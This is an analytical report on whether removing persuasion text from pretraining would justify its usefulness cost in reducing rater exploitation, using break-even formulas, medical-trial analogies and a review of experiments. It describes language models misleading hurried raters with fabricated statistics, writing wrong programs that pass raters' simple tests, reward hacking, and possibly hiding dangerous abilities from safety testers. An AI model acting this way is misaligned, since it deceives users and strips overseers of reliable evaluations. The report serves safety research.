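# How large a fall in rater exploitation would justify filtering persuasion data from pretraining

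## What is persuasion filtering, and what is it meant to prevent?

Persuasion filtering is a proposed safety measure for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Before training a model, a developer would remove text that teaches or displays persuasion and manipulation from the training data. The aim is to make the model worse specifically at winning approval for wrong answers.

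Raters are people who judge a model's answers, and developers use their judgements to train or evaluate the model. Rater exploitation occurs when a model gains approval for a bad answer by misleading the rater, with or without intent. Filtering persuasion data might reduce this, but it might also make the model less useful, because much ordinary work, such as teaching, selling, negotiating and writing cover letters, involves persuasion too.

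### How raters shape a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a language model. They first collect and clean a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. In pretraining, the largest stage, the model learns to predict text over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage in almost any style but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant, partly by training it to imitate example answers and partly by rewarding answers that people approve of. The second method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), called feedback training in this report.

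People cannot read every answer that a training run produces, so developers collect a limited set of ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. During feedback training, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this is far from what developers want, which is correct answers. Experts without a time limit could check correctness properly, but they cost too much to use at scale. Developers use hurried raters instead, and the reward model inherits those raters' weaknesses because it learned from their ratings.

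In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. One question was what redirecting funds towards open-access journals would do. The model chose the wrong one of two options and supported it with fabricated statistics. The rater agreed, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

Now suppose the model had written "I am not sure". The experiment required a choice, so nobody rated such a reply, but arithmetic shows the incentive to pick an option anyway. Say the model has an even chance of picking the right option, and raters approve every right answer and 40% of wrong ones (the rater false positive rate). A confident pick then earns approval 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of the time. "I am not sure" may be the honest answer, but a rater who judges only correctness has no answer to approve. If a better-constructed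 argument raises the false positive rate from 40% to 70%, approval rises to 85%, although the model is still right only half the time.

Tests of real reward models are consistent with this. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including a leader on a standard ranking. All five scored a flatly stated wrong answer higher than the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at identifying it fell by 22.6% on average. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) had already reported that human raters marked down answers that expressed doubt, though they did not favour emphatic answers over plain ones. Time pressure probably makes such biases worse. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists it among the common failures of rating work, since rushed raters may rely on superficial features.

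### The argument for filtering, and where it is weak

Pretraining text contains many examples of persuasion, such as advertisements, sales manuals, political speeches and debate transcripts, as well as research on why they work. A model trained to predict this text learns which persuasive moves tend to come before agreement. Feedback training then reinforces whatever raters approve of. It can only reinforce behavior the model already produces at least occasionally, so a model that has learned more persuasive moves gives it more to reinforce. The argument for filtering is that a model trained without this text would learn fewer of these moves, leaving feedback training with fewer ways to raise approval other than by improving the answers.

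Only the step about feedback training has direct evidence; the others are assumptions. In experiments, Wen and colleagues found that approval rose after feedback training while correctness barely changed.

Persuasion filtering assumes that models learn to exploit raters from text a filter could pick out. But people argue for things everywhere, including in documents nobody would label as persuasive. Some rater exploitation also has nothing to do with rhetoric. Wen and colleagues ran a programming task in which raters checked programs mostly by writing a few simple tests. After feedback training, the model produced wrong programs that passed those tests and were harder to read. A model could learn to do that from pretraining data with no persuasion text in it.

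It is equally unclear whether filtering removes a skill the way it removes a fact. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on dangerous biology and found that the resulting models lacked that knowledge. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from only a small subset of documents, but not for propensities such as producing toxic text. Persuasion seems to involve both. The experimental literature on loss aversion (people's tendency to feel a loss more than an equal gain) is knowledge, but building a fluent case for a conclusion already chosen is closer to a habit, and examples of it appear throughout the corpus.

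For filtering to work, the model must also not regain the skill in later training. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that a modest amount of further training on pairs of claims and arguments made a small model more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations. If persuasiveness is that easy to add on purpose, feedback training may add it unintentionally.

No published experiment appears to have removed persuasion text from pretraining and then measured rater exploitation. Every estimate of the effect is therefore based on results from filtering other kinds of text.

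### What a filter does

Developers usually filter data by scoring each document with a classifier, a model that sorts documents, and removing every document that scores above a chosen threshold. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used this method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to remove text about weapons of mass destruction. They say the threshold controls the tradeoff between safety and usefulness.

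Suppose a classifier scores documents from 0 to 1 for how much they teach manipulation. A guide to tricking pensioners into revealing their bank details might score 0.98, a textbook chapter on anchoring (people's tendency to stay close to the first number they hear) 0.7, and a newspaper editorial 0.3. A filter that removes every document scoring above 0.9 would remove only the scam guide. With a threshold of 0.6 it would also remove the textbook chapter, and with a threshold of 0.2 it would remove the editorial too. Lowering the threshold catches more manipulative documents but also removes more harmless ones.

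What gets filtered depends on what the score measures as well as on the threshold. Someone must first decide what it measures, by labelling examples or writing a definition, and a classifier trained on scam scripts will rank documents differently from one trained on psychology journals. This is harder for persuasion than for biology. O'Brien and colleagues could use a keyword search to send their classifier only the documents that contained two or more terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92% of pretraining documents stayed in without further review, and the classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that training took. Persuasion has no such vocabulary to search for, and a con artist's script may contain no technical terms.

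A persuasion filter would have to rely more heavily on a classifier that judges meaning. *Position* (2026), a critique of alignment methods as potential tools of censorship, notes that keyword filters suit specific facts and events, whereas model-based filters can remove abstract concepts or viewpoints. Persuasion filtering needs that ability, but a censor would want it too. A developer who trains a classifier to detect "manipulative" political writing will have trouble showing that it doesn't just flag writing from one side.

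A developer could choose among at least three scopes.

The narrowest filter removes manuals of manipulation, such as scam scripts, guides to coercive control and playbooks for disinformation. A model would lose little of value without them, except perhaps some ability to recognise scams. But removing so little text probably wouldn't change much. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that a small model's score for attempting persuasion on conspiracy topics rose from 23% to 59% after it was fine-tuned on harmless persuasive text. The test used fine-tuning rather than pretraining and measured attempts rather than success, but it suggests that a model can carry persuasive behaviour over from harmless material to harmful topics.

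A wider filter would remove all research on influence and cognitive bias, including much of social psychology, behavioural economics, marketing and the study of negotiation. That research also helps a model warn someone against taking a bad loan, or explain to a hospital why patients skip appointments.

The widest scope is all persuasive writing, including advertisements, court briefs, sermons, product reviews and many forum posts. At this scope, the category becomes hard to define. *Politicians vs ChatGPT* (2024), a study of political language, treats persuasion as ubiquitous in human communication and reserves "manipulation" for persuasion that benefits the speaker at the hearer's expense. That distinction is sensible in ethics, but a classifier can use only the text, which often does not show who benefited.

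*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a broad filter for text about AI, designed to lose harmless documents rather than miss relevant ones. The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and other documents from the same collection replaced what it removed. The paper describes the method as too crude for production use. AI is a much narrower subject than persuasion, so the broadest persuasion filter could well remove more.

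### Who has proposed it

The fullest public proposal is legal rather than technical. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (2025), an essay in Noema, Penn State law professor Martin Skladany asks lawmakers to prohibit AI developers from training on behavioural economics and neuroscience. He calls such bans "datarails", by analogy with the guardrails that limit a model's output. The behavioural economics topics he lists include framing effects, herd behaviour, loss aversion, choice overload, present bias, the endowment effect and anchoring. The neuroscience he lists includes research on how brain regions interact and on how time pressure, rewards and punishments affect decisions. Together, these topics roughly match the research scope. He is concerned with consumers and voters and does not discuss raters, so applying his proposal to rater exploitation extends it.

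Skladany expects companies to object that they can hardly make a model unlearn what it has absorbed. He calls this a smokescreen, since they can pay to retrain the model, and deleting text from their own dataset is easier than policing uploads from hundreds of millions of users. He cites China's removal of discussion of Tiananmen Square from its internet as an example of successful scrubbing. This is some evidence that filtering is feasible, but it is unlikely to reassure anyone who worries about censorship. It also addresses only the work of deleting the text. The larger drawback may be what the model can no longer do for its users, and Skladany would therefore allow exceptions for limited systems in medicine and public health and for specialised educational tools behind a firewall.

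He also grants that AI might work out human weaknesses by itself from the way people communicate, but replies that this future possibility does not excuse developers from acting now. That reply is fair for manipulation in general but much weaker for rater exploitation, because feedback training already uses thousands of human judgements to find out what people approve of. Rediscovering raters' weaknesses would therefore be a foreseeable effect of ordinary training.

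Skladany accepts that some actors will cheat but holds that imperfect rules are better than none. He suggests that developers document what they exclude and disclose random samples of their training data, that governments probe models for the forbidden content, and that outside hackers who find it receive bounties. A developer who filters by choice doesn't need these enforcement measures, though probing would still help check whether the filter had worked.

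Chen and colleagues end their post on weapons text with a different suggestion, which is to consider filtering out AI research papers that describe effective strategies for AI misbehaviour, such as deception, sabotage and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward), along with documents that encourage such behaviour. The resulting models might be less capable of misbehaving and less inclined to do so. This filter would target text about AI misbehaviour, which only partly overlaps with text about human psychology. A paper showing how models mislead raters would presumably be among the first documents removed, while marketing textbooks would stay in the training data.

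### Why "it would help" is not enough

Suppose all the assumptions held and filtering did reduce rater exploitation. The gain would come only from the answers that would otherwise have misled someone. The loss could touch any answer that draws on the missing text, every day the model is in use. A filter that removes a tenth of the exploitation might be a bargain for a model that gives medical advice and a waste for one that mostly tidies spreadsheets. The decision needs four quantities:

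- The exploitation rate, *p*, is the share of all answers that are bad and that raters accept because the model misled them.
- The harm per exploited answer, *h*, is the damage one such answer does, in units of the value of one ordinary good answer.
- The usefulness cost, *c*, is the average value lost per answer because of filtering, in the same units.
- The relative reduction, *r*, is the fraction of the exploitation rate that filtering removes in the deployed model, after post-training has had its chance to put the skill back.

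The first three fix the bar that *r* has to clear, the break-even reduction *r\** = *c* / (*p* × *h*).

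## When is filtering worth its cost?

Filtering is worth its cost when the harm it prevents, counted in ordinary good answers, is larger than the usefulness it removes.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and its exploitation rate *p* is 2%, so 200 answers exploit the rater. If each of these does enough harm to cancel the benefit of five good answers (*h* = 5), together they cancel the benefit of 1,000. A filter that removes a fraction *r* of the exploitation prevents the same fraction of this harm, so its benefit per answer, measured in good answers, is *r* × *p* × *h*.

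The cost per answer has two parts:

*c* = (share of tasks affected) × (fraction of value lost on them) + (fixed cost / number of answers)

Many tasks, such as tidying a spreadsheet, lose nothing when persuasion data is filtered out. If 10% of tasks lose 2% of their value, the average loss is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, equivalent to losing 20 good answers in every 10,000. Filtering also has a fixed cost, which covers building the classifier, running it over the training data and any extra training. The developer pays this once, however many answers the model gives.

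Filtering pays when *r* × *p* × *h* is greater than *c*. Dividing both sides by *p* × *h* gives the break-even reduction:

*r* > *r\** = *c* / (*p* × *h*)

With the numbers above and no fixed cost, *r\** = 0.002 / (0.02 × 5) = 2%. A fixed cost worth 10 million good answers, spread over 10 billion answers, adds 0.001 to *c* and raises *r\** to 3%. Spread over only 100 million answers, it adds 0.1 and raises *r\** to 102%, which no filter can reach. The fixed cost can therefore rule out filtering for a small developer that trains a specialised model from scratch, while a company with a very popular model can almost ignore it.

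The value of *h* depends on what answer the user would get from the filtered model instead. If that answer is just as wrong but easier to recognize as wrong, the user avoids acting on it but still has no correct answer. If it is correct, the user gains more. The first case is the safer assumption, because filtering removes ways of defending a wrong answer but doesn't teach the model the right one.

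### Three invented cases

The numbers in this table are invented. In every row the filter affects 10% of tasks, and the fixed cost is zero.

| Case | *p* | *h* | Value lost on affected tasks | *c* | *p* × *h* | *r\** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Medical adviser | 2% | 5 | 2% | 0.002 | 0.1 | 2% |
| (b) Office assistant | 0.5% | 1 | 2% | 0.002 | 0.005 | 40% |
| (c) Office assistant, costlier filter | 0.5% | 1 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.005 | 200% |

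For the medical adviser, filtering loses 20 good answers in every 10,000, while exploitation does as much harm as losing 1,000. The filter therefore breaks even if it prevents 4 of the 200 exploited answers. The office assistant misleads people a quarter as often and does a fifth as much harm each time, so exploitation does only as much harm as losing 50 good answers in 10,000. The filter still loses 20, so it has to prevent 20 of the 50 exploited answers to break even. The required reduction in exploitation rises from 2% to 40% because there is a twentieth as much harm to prevent.

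In case (c), the filter loses 100 good answers in 10,000. Even a perfect filter would save only 50, so filtering isn't worthwhile however much it reduces exploitation. A developer can easily check for this first by comparing *c* with *p* × *h*, the total harm from exploitation. If *c* is larger, there is no need to run an experiment on *r*.

The formula is accurate only if the exploited answers that filtering prevents are as harmful, on average, as exploited answers overall, and they may not be. Suppose half of a model's exploited answers are glib arguments with a harm of 1, and half are broken programs that pass a rater's tests, with a harm of 9. The average harm is 5. If a persuasion filter removes a fifth of the glib arguments and none of the broken programs, exploitation falls by 10%. Under the formula, harm also falls by 10%, but the actual reduction is 2%. When harms vary this much,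 a developer should calculate the benefit separately for each kind of task and add up the results.

Doctors face a similar decision when a treatment has side effects for everyone who takes it but helps only a few. They often describe such a treatment by its number needed to treat, which is how many patients must take it to prevent one bad outcome. In 2001 Sinclair and colleagues proposed a threshold for this number, defined as the most patients a clinician would be willing to treat to prevent one such outcome, given the side effects and the expense. *Risk Threshold for Starting Low Dose Aspirin in Pregnancy to Prevent Preeclampsia* applies this threshold to aspirin.

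For filtering, the equivalent threshold is *h* / *c*, the number of answers a developer should be willing to filter to prevent one exploited answer. It is 2,500 for the medical adviser, 500 for the office assistant, and 100 for the office assistant with the filter that reduces usefulness more. The office assistant misleads someone once in 200 answers, so even a perfect filter would have to cover 200 answers for each exploited answer it prevented. *Selecting patients for randomized trials* points out that the threshold does not depend on how common the bad outcome is. A developer can therefore decide how much usefulness to give up to prevent a given harm before anyone has measured *p*, when it is harder to choose a threshold to suit the result they want.

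A ratio of cost to exploited answers prevented can be the same for a good filter and a bad one. Suppose one filter prevents 10 exploited answers in 10,000 and also adds 20 good answers, because the text it removed was mostly spam. Another causes 10 more exploited answers and loses 20 good ones. Both have a cost of −2 good answers per exploited answer prevented. Health economists avoid this problem by calculating a net benefit, which *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria* defines as the value of the extra effect minus the extra cost. For filtering, that is *r* × *p* × *h* − *c*. With *h* = 1, the two filters score +30 and −30 per 10,000 answers. The break-even reduction shows how large a fall in exploitation would justify filtering, but a developer who has actual results should use the net benefit.

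### When another remedy comes first

The threshold *r\** assumes the model has no other protection, but a developer can also give raters more time or better tools, or change how feedback training uses their ratings. Suppose such a remedy already removes a fraction *a* of the exploitation, and filtering still removes a fraction *r* of what remains. Filtering then acts on only (1 − *a*) × *p*, while its cost is unchanged, so the threshold rises to *r\** / (1 − *a*).

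If the other remedy removes 60% of exploited answers, the threshold for the medical adviser rises from 2% to 5%, which is still easy to meet. For the office assistant, it rises from 40% to 100%. Only 20 of the assistant's 50 exploited answers per 10,000 remain, and their harm equals the cost of the filter, so even a perfect filter would only break even.

The effects would not multiply if both remedies worked on the same answers. Suppose the filter alone would prevent 20 of every 100 exploited answers, and giving raters more time would catch 60. If the effects multiplied, the filter would remove a fifth of the remaining 40. But if the filter prevents only fabricated statistics, and raters with more time already catch those, it adds nothing. If the raters catch 60 broken programs and the filter prevents 20 of the other 40 answers, it removes half of what is left. The true figure could be anywhere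 between zero and a half, depending on the overlap.

Feedback training reinforces whatever still wins raters' approval, so if raters become good at checking statistics, a model may rely more on confident tone or selective quotation. Filtering persuasion data might then matter more, or it might only push the model towards exploits that don't involve rhetoric.

We can find out by applying the other remedy to two models and filtering the training data of only one. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes the same design for drugs. In an add-on study, patients receive either the new drug or a placebo on top of established therapy. New heart failure drugs were tested this way, and each one that succeeded became part of the background treatment in the next drug's trial.

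A weak comparison can make a poor option look good. Sacristán, Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues (2020), in *Some reflections on the use of inappropriate comparators in CEA*, show this with invented treatments. They measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. A new treatment costs $60,000 and yields 0.8 QALYs, while the existing one costs $58,000 and yields 0.4, so the new one appears to cost only $5,000 per extra QALY. That figure is low because the existing treatment is itself bad value. Compared with a reference treatment that costs $5,000 and yields 0.25 QALYs, the new one costs $100,000 per extra QALY.

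An experiment that compares persuasion filtering with ordinary feedback training by hurried raters would also use the wrong baseline, because the developer's real alternative is the best remedy it could afford without filtering.

### Rare, very large harms

The value of *h* is an average over exploited answers, most of which do modest damage. But raters also help decide whether a model is safe to release. If a model misled them about its safety, they might approve a dangerous model, which could do far more harm than any bad answer to a customer.

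Let *q* be the probability that this happens during the model's lifetime, *H* the harm in units of one good answer, and *N* the number of answers the model gives. Spread over all the answers, the expected harm is *q* × *H* / *N*. If filtering reduces this risk by the same fraction *r* as ordinary exploitation, the break-even reduction becomes:

*r\** = *c* / (*p* × *h* + *q* × *H* / *N*)

In case (c), no reduction was large enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model in this case gives 10 billion answers and the disaster would do as much harm as 10 trillion good answers do good. The disaster's harm would then be a thousand times the value of everything the model produces.

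| Probability of disaster (*q*) | Expected harm per answer from disaster | *r\** in case (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 200% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 167% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |

If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, about 95% of the expected harm comes from the disaster, and the measured quantities *p* and *h* hardly matter. A filter that was clearly a waste of money is now worthwhile if it removes a tenth of the exploitation.

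Should a developer let one small probability decide whether to filter? *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every answer to the general question is uncomfortable. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, and each later swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by another 0.1%. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket for an unimaginably long life that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

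Someone who accepts every trade of a slightly lower probability for a much larger gain is what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, meaning willing to give up any sure good for a minute chance of something vast enough. Anyone who stops trading is timid, because at some point they refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. The only alternative is to deny that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas note that the same problem arises for harms. They doubt that harms reach a limit beyond which more suffering hardly counts, and they think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about harms.

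That supports including the disaster term, as does the practical problem that small risks add up. A developer who ignores every risk below 1 in 10,000 may take a thousand decisions that each carry a risk of 1 in 100,000, for a total risk of about 1%.

A large *H* is not enough on its own to decide whether to filter. The opposing argument, that a large enough *H* would justify any filter however much usefulness it destroyed, would equally justify every other precaution with some chance of preventing a disaster, including ones that conflict. For example, someone could argue for training on more persuasion text, so that models become better at warning safety testers about manipulation.

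Neither argument addresses the main difficulty, which is that nobody knows whether *q* is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. People insure against risks of 1 in 10,000, which are nothing like the devil's final ticket, but an estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 would raise *r\** from 10% to more than 100%. A developer can therefore pick the higher estimate to justify filtering or the lower one to justify not filtering.

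It is more informative to calculate how likely the disaster would have to be for filtering to be worthwhile. In case (c), a filter that removes 10% of exploitation is worthwhile if *q* is at least about 1 in 10,500. It is easier to argue about whether that is plausible than to agree on an estimate of *q*.

They should also question whether *r* is the same for both kinds of harm. A filter that stops a model from padding wrong answers with convincing arguments may do little to stop it from hiding dangerous abilities from its testers. The disaster term also raises the value of every remedy that lowers *q*, not just filtering. If independent experts could check models before release at a lower cost, their checks would account for most of that value, and filtering would have to be judged on how much it reduced the remaining risk.

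### A fixed ceiling on exploitation

A developer might prefer a rule that needs fewer estimates, such as a ceiling of, say, 0.5% on the share of the model's answers that mislead people. Drug regulators use a related limit for side effects. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a trial can test whether a drug raises the risk of harm by more than an acceptable amount.

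Once chosen, a ceiling is easy to audit and requires no estimate of *h* or *c*. But it can prevent filtering that would be worthwhile. The medical adviser would have to cut its exploitation rate from 2% to 0.5%, a 75% reduction, although any relative reduction above 2% would justify filtering. If filtering achieved a 50% reduction, the model would fail the test and might never reach users. The office assistant already meets the ceiling, so its developer would not filter at all, even if filtering would remove 60% of the exploitation, enough to justify it.

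Ceilings make more sense where people have a right not to suffer a harm, or where *h* is so large that nobody wants to weigh it against benefits. Even then, a ceiling only requires that the model improve, and gives no reason to choose filtering over other ways of improving it.

### A fixed limit on lost capability

The opposite rule is to limit the damage filtering may do, so a developer could accept any persuasion filter that makes the model at most slightly worse. Medical researchers have methods for testing such a claim, because they often want to know whether a new drug is acceptably close to an existing one.

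The method is a non-inferiority trial. Researchers set a margin in advance, which is the largest loss they would accept, and then compare the two drugs. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the loss must be below the margin, not just the measured loss, so a trial is unlikely to pass if the true loss exceeds the margin.

The FDA gives the example of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In earlier trials, the existing drug, streptokinase, had reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, or 2.1 points on a cautious estimate. If reteplase were 2.1 points worse than streptokinase, it might save nobody. Clinicians decided that it should lose no more than half of that benefit, so the margin was 1.05 points. The trial ruled out a loss that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

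The unfiltered model corresponds to the existing drug. Suppose the filtered model loses an estimated 0.3% of its usefulness, with a confidence interval from 0.1% to 0.9%. It passes the test if the margin is 1% and fails if the margin is 0.5%. Because the whole interval is above zero, the filtered model is almost certainly worse than the unfiltered one, so passing means only that the loss is tolerable.

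How much loss is tolerable depends on the benefit of filtering. A filter that removes 10% of exploitation justifies a loss of up to 1% for the medical adviser (0.1 × 0.02 × 5) but only 0.05% for the office assistant (0.1 × 0.005 × 1). With a standard margin of 1%, the office assistant's developer could accept a loss twenty times larger than the benefit justifies.

Regulators disagree about whether other advantages should widen the margin. The FDA accepts that a larger loss of effectiveness may be justified if the drug proves to have an important advantage, for instance in safety. The European Medicines Agency is stricter and would not let researchers plan a trial with a wider margin because of assumed advantages, although it can weigh those advantages once the trial has demonstrated them. The stricter rule suits persuasion filtering better because the reduction in rater exploitation is still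 unproven. A developer should not use that reduction in advance to justify a larger loss.

A non-inferiority trial is also easier to pass if it is done badly. Sloppy work tends to hide differences between treatments, which makes a drug more likely to fail an ordinary trial but more likely to pass a non-inferiority trial. Similarly, a developer who tested a persuasion-filtered model only on algebra and trivia would find almost no loss, even if the filter had badly damaged the model's ability to draft an appeal or coach a salesperson.

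The European guideline's preferred safeguard, where it is ethical, is a third group of patients who receive a placebo. If the trial can't distinguish the existing drug from the placebo, it can't show much about the new one either. A developer could likewise test a deliberately damaged model, perhaps one trained without any persuasive writing. If the test misses that damage, it isn't sensitive enough to show that a narrower filter is acceptable. A developer that can't afford a test that detects losses as small as 0.2% doesn't know whether the filter is acceptable. The agency considers it bad practice to choose a wider margin to suit the available test.

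### Choosing among undominated options

A developer can choose among several filters, other remedies, and combinations of them. Health economists have a standard procedure for comparing such options, which *Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies* applies to preventing blood clots after joint replacement. They rank the options by cost and discard any that cost more and achieve less than another. They also discard an option if a mixture of two others would achieve more for less. Then they compare each remaining option with the next cheaper one.

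In the following invented example, the medical adviser gives 200 exploited answers in 10,000. Better rating removes half of the exploitation. The three filters, which match the scopes described earlier, remove 20%, 25% and 40% of what remains. Losses are measured in good answers per 10,000.

| Option | Cost | Exploited answers prevented | Cost of each additional answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
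| Better rating only | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Better rating, manuals filter | 30 | 120 | 1 |
| Better rating, research filter | 60 | 125 | Discarded |
| Better rating, all persuasive writing | 110 | 140 | 4 |

Any of these filters used alone would prevent at most 80 exploited answers and cost at least 20, so better rating beats all of them. The research filter drops out for a less obvious reason. The developer could send a quarter of its users to the model with the widest filter and the rest to the model with the manuals filter. That would also prevent 125 exploited answers, at a cost of 50 instead of 60. (Training two models has a fixed cost of its own, so this argument works better for large developers.)

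The step-by-step comparison matters most for the widest filter. Combined with better rating, it loses 110 good answers and prevents 140 exploited ones, or about 0.8 good answers lost for each exploited answer prevented. A developer who thinks an exploited answer does as much harm as a good answer does good might accept that. But for the last 20 exploited answers prevented, the loss is 4 good answers each. The package's favorable average comes mostly from better rating, which the developer can use without the filter.

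The remaining options form what *Cost-effectiveness of early detection of breast cancer in Catalonia (Spain)* calls the cost-effectiveness frontier. Along this frontier, a larger benefit always requires a larger sacrifice, so choosing an option requires someone to decide how much to sacrifice. With *h* = 5, even the widest filter is worthwhile. With *h* = 3, the developer should stop at the manuals filter, and with *h* = 0.5 it should improve its rating without filtering the training data.

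In health care this price is called a cost-effectiveness threshold. *Cost–effectiveness thresholds* explains that it can represent what people would be willing to pay for better health, or the health that other patients lose when money moves to a new treatment. The second meaning applies if a developer limits the total loss of usefulness it will accept from its safety measures. A persuasion filter then uses part of that limit, so it has to prevent more harm than the measure it displaces would have.

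NICE, the body that decides which medicines are good value for England's health service, now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. For very rare diseases, the threshold rises to as much as £300,000, because it is hard to develop treatments and gather evidence for so few patients. The government decided to raise the standard threshold, and NICE explains that a tax-funded service should leave the level of spending to government. Under the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations*, ministers gain a limited power to set the threshold themselves. The government acknowledges that some consultation respondents worried about political interference.

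An AI developer that filters by choice sets its own value for *h*. It has a conflict of interest because it loses sales if its model becomes less useful, while much of the harm from an exploited answer falls on the person who believed it. The developer could make this bias easier to spot by publishing its value for *h* before measuring the filter's effect.

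## How often do models exploit their raters?

Nobody appears to have published the exploitation rate *p* for a deployed model. To measure it, a developer would have to know which answers were wrong, which of the wrong answers raters accepted, and how many of those they would have rejected if the model had not misled them. The closest substitute is an experiment that compares how often people accept a model's wrong answers before and after its feedback training.

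### The founding experiment

Wen and colleagues ran this comparison on question answering and programming. The questions came from QuALITY and were about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model had to choose between two options and argue for its choice. The programming tasks were algorithm problems from APPS, with an average of 34 tests each. They counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

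The researchers hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them three minutes to judge each answer. Another 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers sampled 250 questions from each dataset. Raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from before or after feedback training.

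The researchers tried two reward models for question answering. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, which is roughly how their raters checked programs.

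| Task and reward | Rater false positive rate before | After | Rise in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Question answering, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings.

Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible raters could not have produced this result. Raters also put in just as much effort. They used the full three minutes on both sets of answers and spent slightly longer on programs written after feedback training (558 seconds against 540).

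Wen and colleagues also trained models to maximize correctness instead of approval. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. So rewarding approval, rather than extra training in general, seems to have made wrong answers more convincing.

### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that they set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code. They noticed that after feedback training the question-answering model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

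The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that about 86–88% did not. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the model's response, not the passage.

Feedback training can only make a model more accurate if accuracy earns a higher reward. Here the model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so sounding right was almost the only way to earn more reward. Chandna and colleagues think a commercial developer would treat both problems as major bugs.

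Chandna and colleagues fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during feedback training, whereas in the original setup it stayed around 50%. Reward hacking, which they define as training reward rising while accuracy falls, disappeared.

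Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the missing text was part of the design, because people who rate answers also work with limited information. Wen added that judges in earlier experiments on AI debate had not read the whole story either. This is a reasonable defence of a reward model that imitates a hurried rater, but the judges in the debate experiments had other information, and the original paper doesn't mention the shortened passages. Wen and colleagues also replied that common training software cuts long texts, and that many companies may lack the computing power to train on them, even if the leading developers have it. That could justify some shortening, but the code kept only about an eighth of the text Llama 2 could process.

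The re-examination repaired only one of the three settings and used no human raters. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit might have encouraged the dense, unreadable programs that misled raters, but nobody has rerun the task with these problems fixed.

Chandna and colleagues also ran a version with Llama 3.1 in which they removed the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as one would expect, but the reward hacking did not return. This contradicts their summary, in which they attribute the hacking entirely to the missing text. The newer model or the reasoning step must also have made some difference.

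Their definition of reward hacking is also too narrow to settle the question. It requires accuracy to fall, but Wen and colleagues mainly found that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same. A model could become much more misleading without meeting the definition. Even the repaired model gave wrong answers 28% of the time, and nobody has tested whether raters would accept those answers.

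The re-examination is therefore a good reason not to assume that a well-built training run would show the same 24-point rise, but it is much weaker evidence that the true rise is zero.

### From false positives to *p*

A simple conversion gives the exploitation rate:

*p* = (share of answers that are wrong) × (rise in the rater false positive rate)

In the task-specific setting, about half the answers were wrong and the false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points, so *p* = 0.5 × 0.241, or about 12%. For programming, Chandna and colleagues measured the model's accuracy at 35% before feedback training. If 65% of programs were wrong, the 18.3-point rise also gives about 12%.

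The conversion counts only the rise because raters had already accepted 41% of wrong answers before feedback training. Many of those acceptances must have been guesses, since raters had three minutes to choose between two options. Some were not, because the model sometimes fabricated evidence even then. A persuasion filter might reduce that fabrication too, so 12% could be too low in this respect.

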